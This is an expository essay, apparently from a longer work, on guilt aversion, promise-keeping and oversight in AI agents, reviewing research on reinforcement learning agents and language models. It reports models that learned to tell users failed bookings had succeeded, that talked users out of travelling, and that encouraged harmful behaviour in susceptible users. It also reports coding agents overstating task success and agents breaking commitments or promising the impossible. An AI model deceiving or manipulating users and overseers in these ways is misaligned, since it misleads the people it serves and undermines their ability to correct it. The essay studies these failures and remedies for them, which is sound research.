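The designer of an artificial agent can set how averse it is to disappointing people by including a guilt weight in the reward it learns from, whereas nobody can set this aversion in another person. Researchers have built agents with such a guilt weight, and others have tested whether language models keep promises. A related problem arises when an agent can influence the beliefs about its work held by its overseer, the person or system that judges and can correct it.

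### Agents with a guilt penalty

*Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) applies the trust game's guilt formula to reinforcement learning agents, which try out actions and gradually favour those that earn more reward. The agents' "guilt" is only a deduction from a score.

The agents played Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. In one version, each gets 40 points if both hunt the stag and 20 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 30. Each agent estimates what its partner will do and what the partner thinks the agent will do. It uses these estimates to work out how many points the partner expects. If the partner gets fewer, the agent loses points equal to the difference multiplied by its guilt weight.

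Suppose an agent has a guilt weight of 5 and its partner is going to hunt hares but expects 25 points. If the agent hunts hares too, each gets 20 points. That is 5 less than the partner expected, so the agent loses 25 and ends up with −5. If the agent hunts the stag, it gets nothing, but the partner gets 30 and there is no penalty, so the agent does better with the stag. If the partner had expected only 20, the agent could have hunted hares without a penalty and kept its 20 points, so a 5-point fall in the partner's expectation gains the agent 20 points.

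So the reward does favour lowering the partner's expectation, at least in the short run. Nguyen and colleagues prove that guilt can stop both agents from settling on hares only if each thinks the other expects more than the 20 points it would get there in this version. Below that level, no guilt weight is large enough. Over many rounds, though, an agent would lose by making its partner pessimistic, because the partner would then hunt hares and both would miss the 40 points. The agent needs its partner's trust first, just as B needs A's trust before A enters the trust game.

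The agents can't send messages, so they can lower expectations only by their behaviour. After each game, an agent updates its estimate of the partner's beliefs to reflect what it has just done, and only then calculates its guilt. Suppose the partner hunts the stag and is 90% confident that the agent will too, so the partner expects 36 points. The agent hunts hares, and the partner gets nothing. If the agent gives the new evidence half the weight, its estimate of the partner's confidence drops to 45% and the expected payoff drops to 18, which halves the guilt it then calculates. If it gave the new evidence full weight, it would calculate no guilt after a single game, whereas the Profligate Pal needed years of unpaid loans to lower expectations that far.

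This does little harm in Stag Hunt, where hunting the stag with a willing partner has a higher payoff anyway. In the trust game, it could let B keep the money with almost no guilt. The problem is easy to fix by calculating the guilt before updating the beliefs.

Nguyen and colleagues did not look for agents that exploited the formula, and their results show no sign of any. Their simplest test used a guilt weight of 200, large enough that even a small shortfall brought a heavy penalty. In a version on a small grid, agents that started near the hares and had no guilt penalty quickly learned to catch hares, while the guilt-averse agents learned to catch the stag together.

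A recent successor removes the partner's belief from the formula. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) had two agents take turns choosing between a safe payment for both and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. An agent that chooses the lottery loses reward whenever its partner wins less than the lottery's average prize. In a typical lottery, the low prize is 15 points below the average, so at their main guilt weight of 1.118 the penalty averages about 8.4 points, and the lottery has to beat the safe payment by that much to be worth choosing. Because the average prize depends only on the lottery, the agent can't reduce the penalty by making its partner pessimistic.

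Mehta and Shah estimated the weight, 1.118, from data on 40 people who had made similar choices in a brain scanner. It measures how much more a partner's bad result lowered people's happiness when they had made the choice themselves. Agents with this weight chose the safe payment 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% for people. With a weight of 1 the figure was 39.8%, and with no guilt it was 10.1%. The match is less convincing because the estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so it can't be distinguished from zero statistically, and because Mehta and Shah trained only one pair of agents at each weight.

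Their design also has a drawback that matters more for promises. An agent that promised its partner a safe payment and then chose the lottery would receive the same penalty as one that had promised nothing.

### Promises by language models

Language models can make promises in words, and three studies from 2026 examine what happens to them.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They used six standard games with groups of three to five players. In one, somebody has to volunteer for a task that lowers their own payoff, or everyone suffers. In another, the players share a lake that collapses if they catch too many fish. The model reads every player's public announcement, including its own, and then privately chooses what to do. On average, the models departed from their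 announcements in 56.6% of cases.

That rate includes departures that hurt nobody. If three players have announced that they will volunteer and the group needs only one, a player who backs out raises their own payoff without harming the others. Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the departures by their effect on the model's own payoff and on the group. Most served the model's own payoff, but models with similar overall rates differed in how often they also harmed the group. They also had another model rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 departures. For most of the models, the reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

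A more basic doubt is whether these announcements count as promises, since the researchers wrote them and assigned them to the models so that every model would face the same choices. Principle F requires a promisor to give the assurance voluntarily, and if someone else signed a person's name to a promise, she could fairly say that it wasn't hers. Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well. This is plausible if only payoffs affect the model's choices, but less so if the model treats its own word differently from someone else's, as many of the people in Vanberg's experiment did.

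In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises that the agent can't keep. For example, a chatbot may answer "I'll remind you tomorrow" even though it runs only when the user writes to it. They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises and gave them to models in five set-ups. One had no tools, one had only basic tools such as a clock, and the other three each added one of a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff.

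Four small open models were given no tools and no information about when they would run. In 45.9% of their replies, they promised something impossible or said they had already done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, did so in 4.4% of its replies, though it also judged its own replies. It mostly avoided these failures by declining or asking a question. Even with a suitable tool, every model sometimes promised a reminder without setting one.

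A person who finds she can't keep a promise can still warn the promisee, but this chatbot can't, because it won't be running when the reminder is due. Its only chance to be accurate is when it makes the promise, so everything depends on Principle D's duty to take care before raising expectations. Telling the small models when they would run nearly halved their failures in set-ups where they couldn't do what the user asked, but made no difference where they had a scheduler. Firm instructions to use the right tool or say no removed most of the failures, but also caused the most refusals of requests the models could have met. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones removed more failures and caused fewer needless refusals.

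The third study, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is about release. An assistant in a team's group chat has promised Alice something, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. Then Alice, a colleague she has put in charge of the matter, another colleague, her manager or a bot tries to cancel the promise. Wei and colleagues ran 1,440 such episodes on each of six models. They treat the promise as owed to Alice, so only she, someone she names or someone the team's policy authorises can cancel it. A manager's rank isn't enough. This is close to Owens's view that the promisee holds the right to decide.

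The models made opposite mistakes, keeping promises that Alice had cancelled and dropping promises that she had not. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out the promise in 69% of episodes in which Alice had plainly cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation and then booked the room anyway a few turns later. Two larger models rarely did this, but when a colleague with no authority told them not to bother, they dropped the promise 89% and 83% of the time. Some of that was forgetting, since the same two models dropped the promise in 31% and 17% of episodes in which nobody had cancelled it. When Alice cancelled the promise and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models usually obeyed the colleague.

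With a policy paragraph stating who may cancel a promise, the larger models mostly stopped obeying the wrong person, but the smaller ones still carried out cancelled promises. To avoid that, a model needed a ledger recording whether it still owed the promise. Four of the five models that kept such a ledger themselves stopped carrying out cancelled promises. For GPT-6 Luna, adding the ledger to the policy raised the share of fully correct episodes from 49% to 83%.

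None of these studies by itself shows an agent manipulating a promisee to escape a duty. The models in Shi and colleagues' games couldn't contact anyone after the announcements. The models in Tang and colleagues' tests left users expecting too much, but couldn't escape any duty by doing so. In the group chat, the cancellations were scripted, and the assistant gained nothing by accepting them. The trust game with an optional second message would test for such manipulation directly if player B were an agent that had made its own promise.

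### Raising an overseer's beliefs

Suppose an agent has agreed to fix ten bugs in a program and has fixed four. If it loses a point for each fix its user expects but doesn't get, it loses six points. It can recover them by fixing the other six bugs or by persuading the user to expect only four fixes. Now suppose it instead earns a point for each bug its overseer believes it has fixed. An accurate report earns four points, but a false report that all ten are fixed earns ten if the overseer believes it. Under either scheme, the agent can improve its score by changing what someone believes instead of fixing more bugs.

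An agent bound by expectations has an incentive to lower them, while an agent rewarded for approval has an incentive to make people think it has done more. An agent with both kinds of reward would do best if its overseer expected little beforehand and was very impressed afterwards.

An overseer may also be unable to tell whether a promise was kept. Tom will know on Saturday whether Ruth has come, but an overseer may never learn that six faults remain. The overseer is more like Harold, whose friend could reveal his secret without his finding out. In economic terms, the agent resembles the player who cares only about being blamed.

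An overseer's claim to accurate reports also need not rest on a promise. A safety team that audits an agent is entitled to them because of its job, even if the agent has never promised them. Tom can let Ruth off for any reason he likes, but an auditor who acts for other people may have no authority to waive an accurate report. Making the duty depend on the overseer's trust would also be the wrong way round for oversight, because an agent with a record of false reports would then owe its overseer less accuracy than a reliable one, just as the Pal owes less than an honest borrower.

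There is much more experimental evidence about agents that raise beliefs than about agents that lower them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the users couldn't see. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so during training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

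Sometimes it learned to talk them out of travelling instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Of these studies, this comes closest to Ruth's problem. Like her invented roadworks, the question makes the user want the service less, so that failing to provide it no longer disappoints them. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, that model caught false statements more easily than discouragement. The lies about bookings stopped, but the discouragement became more common.

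In another task, users told the model about problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the rest sensible advice. All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues chose tasks in which they expected trouble, so the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so among real users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduced the targeting of susceptible users in a similar set-up, but found that training a model to be empathetic normally makes it more willing to endorse what users have done, whoever they are.

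Coding agents sometimes give users inaccurate reports of ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified inaccurate claims in such reports and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated how far the task had succeeded. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the work to a different place from the one linked to the user's request, so the user still didn't have it. The agent may have made a mistake, and an inaccurate report doesn't show that an agent was trying to impress anybody.

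Training could still encourage such reports without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents often leave work unfinished and report on it misleadingly. It suggests that an evaluator who can't check the work may rate an honest report of partial success below a false report of complete success. If so, training would penalise honest reports. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the agents always finished them, and so never learned the difference between finishing a task and saying they had finished it.

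An overseer's beliefs about an agent's abilities can also affect how the agent is trained. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people whose ratings of an agent's behaviour are used to train it. A rater who wrongly assumes that the agent will always act perfectly may favour a fast but dangerous route over a slow and safe one. Training then steers the agent towards the dangerous route, where its mistakes could be catastrophic. This can happen even if the agent did nothing to make the rater overestimate it.

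### What the remedies cost

Forbidding agents to lie would help, but it would not remove the incentive. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) shows how a player can steer another by telling only the truth. In the paper's simplest example, A goes left or right, and B then chooses between two outcomes. Left gives A either 0 or 2, and right gives A either 1 or 3. A can't predict B's choice, so A compares the worst cases and goes right. B then picks the outcome that gives A 3 and B 2.

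But B can do better by committing, before A moves, to an outcome that gives A 2 if A goes left. The worst case on the left is now 2, which is better than the worst case of 1 on the right, so A goes left. B tells no lies and keeps the commitment, yet A ends up with 2 instead of 3, and B with 3 instead of 2. In a longer game with n decisions for each player, B needs at most n such disclosures to reach any outcome that can be reached in this way. The result depends on A being very cautious, since an A who could predict B's choices would have gone right.

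Designers can instead change what the agent gains from a change in belief. In the trust game, B promised to roll, A was 80% confident that he would, and her confidence then fell to 30%. Rolling is worth 10 to B. With a guilt weight of 1, and a cost of k for talking her down, keeping the money is worth the following:

| B's guilt depends on | If B talks A down | If A loses confidence on her own |
|---|---|---|
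| What A expects now | 11 − k | 11 |
| What A expected just after the promise | 6 − k | 6 |
| What A would expect now if B had said nothing more | 6 − k | 11 |

**Recording the expectation.** In the middle row, the designer chooses to measure guilt against what A expected at the earlier date. This requires a good estimate of that expectation and a record of it that the agent can't alter. A weak promise would still bind the agent less.

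A recorded expectation also can't rise. Nguyen and colleagues compared their agents with guilt-averse agents that never updated their estimates of what their partners believed. The agents that never updated cooperated less, especially when they started out unlikely to hunt the stag, presumably because an expectation that stays low gives them little to feel guilty about. The problem should be smaller with promises, because a promise would normally raise the expectation before anyone recorded it. But if B later encourages A to count on him more, and she does, the record will understate what he owes her.

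**Ignoring effects that run through beliefs.** The bottom row follows a proposal by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as people's beliefs or preferences, "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. The agent evaluates each action by the reward that action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. The agent still counts the action's other effects, but not those that pass through the delicate part, so it has no incentive to control that part. If the default is to say nothing more to A, B gains nothing by lowering her expectations.

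In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the modified objective takes the long path, because even after pushing the person it would value the short path as if they were still standing there. But if the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.

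This is why the bottom row still gives B 11 when A loses confidence by herself. Such an agent would never drug Tom to make him forget the cottage, but it would be free to rent the cottage out if he forgot on his own. It could also benefit from its own accidents. When Farquhar and colleagues made their agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then deliberately took the short path. Freezing the belief at its value just after the promise would prevent this and make the bottom row match the middle one.

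The broader method also requires a causal model of how the agent's actions affect beliefs, and some way to observe those beliefs. For effects beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the quantities involved, so designers have to rely on simulations or extra assumptions. Someone has to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral question.

Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee a good result either. In a simulation of content recommendation, Farquhar and colleagues' method slowed the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, an agent that was often late for unrelated reasons could reduce a promisee's trust without any incentive to do so.

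A warning does good only by changing what the promisee believes. If Ruth ignored every effect that came through Tom's beliefs, she would see no benefit in calling to warn him, even though the call lets him book a taxi and catch his $400 flight. A designer can avoid this problem by using the recorded expectation only in the guilt term and basing the rest of the reward on what happens to Tom.

Another approach is to define a commitment by the agent's actions and leave expectations out. In *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, Durfee and Singh (2015) point out that an agent in an uncertain world controls its actions but not their outcomes. They propose that an agent keeps a commitment if it follows a plan that would, on average, bring about the promised result with at least the promised probability.

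In their example, a robot can open a gate for a user by pressing a switch that works 70% of the time. If it promises at least a 90% chance that the gate will open, it has to be ready to press the switch twice, which gives a 91% chance. If both attempts fail, it has kept its commitment even though the gate is still shut. If it plans to leave after one attempt because a crowd may gather, it breaks the commitment, even if it warns the user and she stops expecting the gate to open. Ruth's plan to toss a coin on Saturday and honestly tell Tom the odds would fail for the same reason.

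This gives the agent something close to a fixed duty, but it makes breaches harder to detect. A user who sees only a closed gate can't tell whether the robot pressed the switch twice or not at all. The agent can also protect itself by promising very little. Durfee and Singh warn that conditions can make a commitment worthless, for example if an agent commits to a goal only until a better one comes along. A definition based on actions also doesn't determine when the agent may stop. If the user has gone home, someone has to be able to release the robot, so the robot would also need a rule like the one in Wei and colleagues' group chat and a record of who has used it.

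These remedies don't transfer easily to overseers. An agent that has made a promise uses the promisee's belief only as a standard for judging the result, and a designer can substitute another standard. But when an agent works for its overseer's approval, the overseer's belief is how the result gets measured. If the agent ignored every effect of its work on that belief, it could no longer learn anything from a rating, so the overseer has to improve how they measure the result instead.

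*RLHS* (2025) argues that rewarding an AI system for immediate ratings encourages it to give users unrealistically high expectations. It proposes delaying the rating until after a simulation of what would happen to the user next. For example, a traveller whose booking doesn't exist would rate the assistant after being turned away at the airport. The method did better than training on immediate ratings, but it depends on the simulation predicting the consequences correctly.

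The evaluator can also choose more carefully what to reward. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a person trying to pick the better informed of two AI systems. If the reward simply rose with her belief that a system was well informed, each system would gain by giving answers she was already inclined to accept. In the model, she can counteract this through how she decides which system to reward.

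Finally, the overseer can check the work. The agent that has fixed four faults can claim ten. If the overseer checks a fifth of its reports and, on finding a false one, gives the agent the four points it earned minus a penalty, a false report earns 8.8 points on average, less a fifth of the penalty, while an honest one earns 4. The penalty has to exceed 24 points for honesty to earn more. If the overseer can check only one report in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 114 points. Checking is likely to take the most effort on long and difficult tasks, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* points out that on these tasks claiming success also takes the least effort compared with achieving it.
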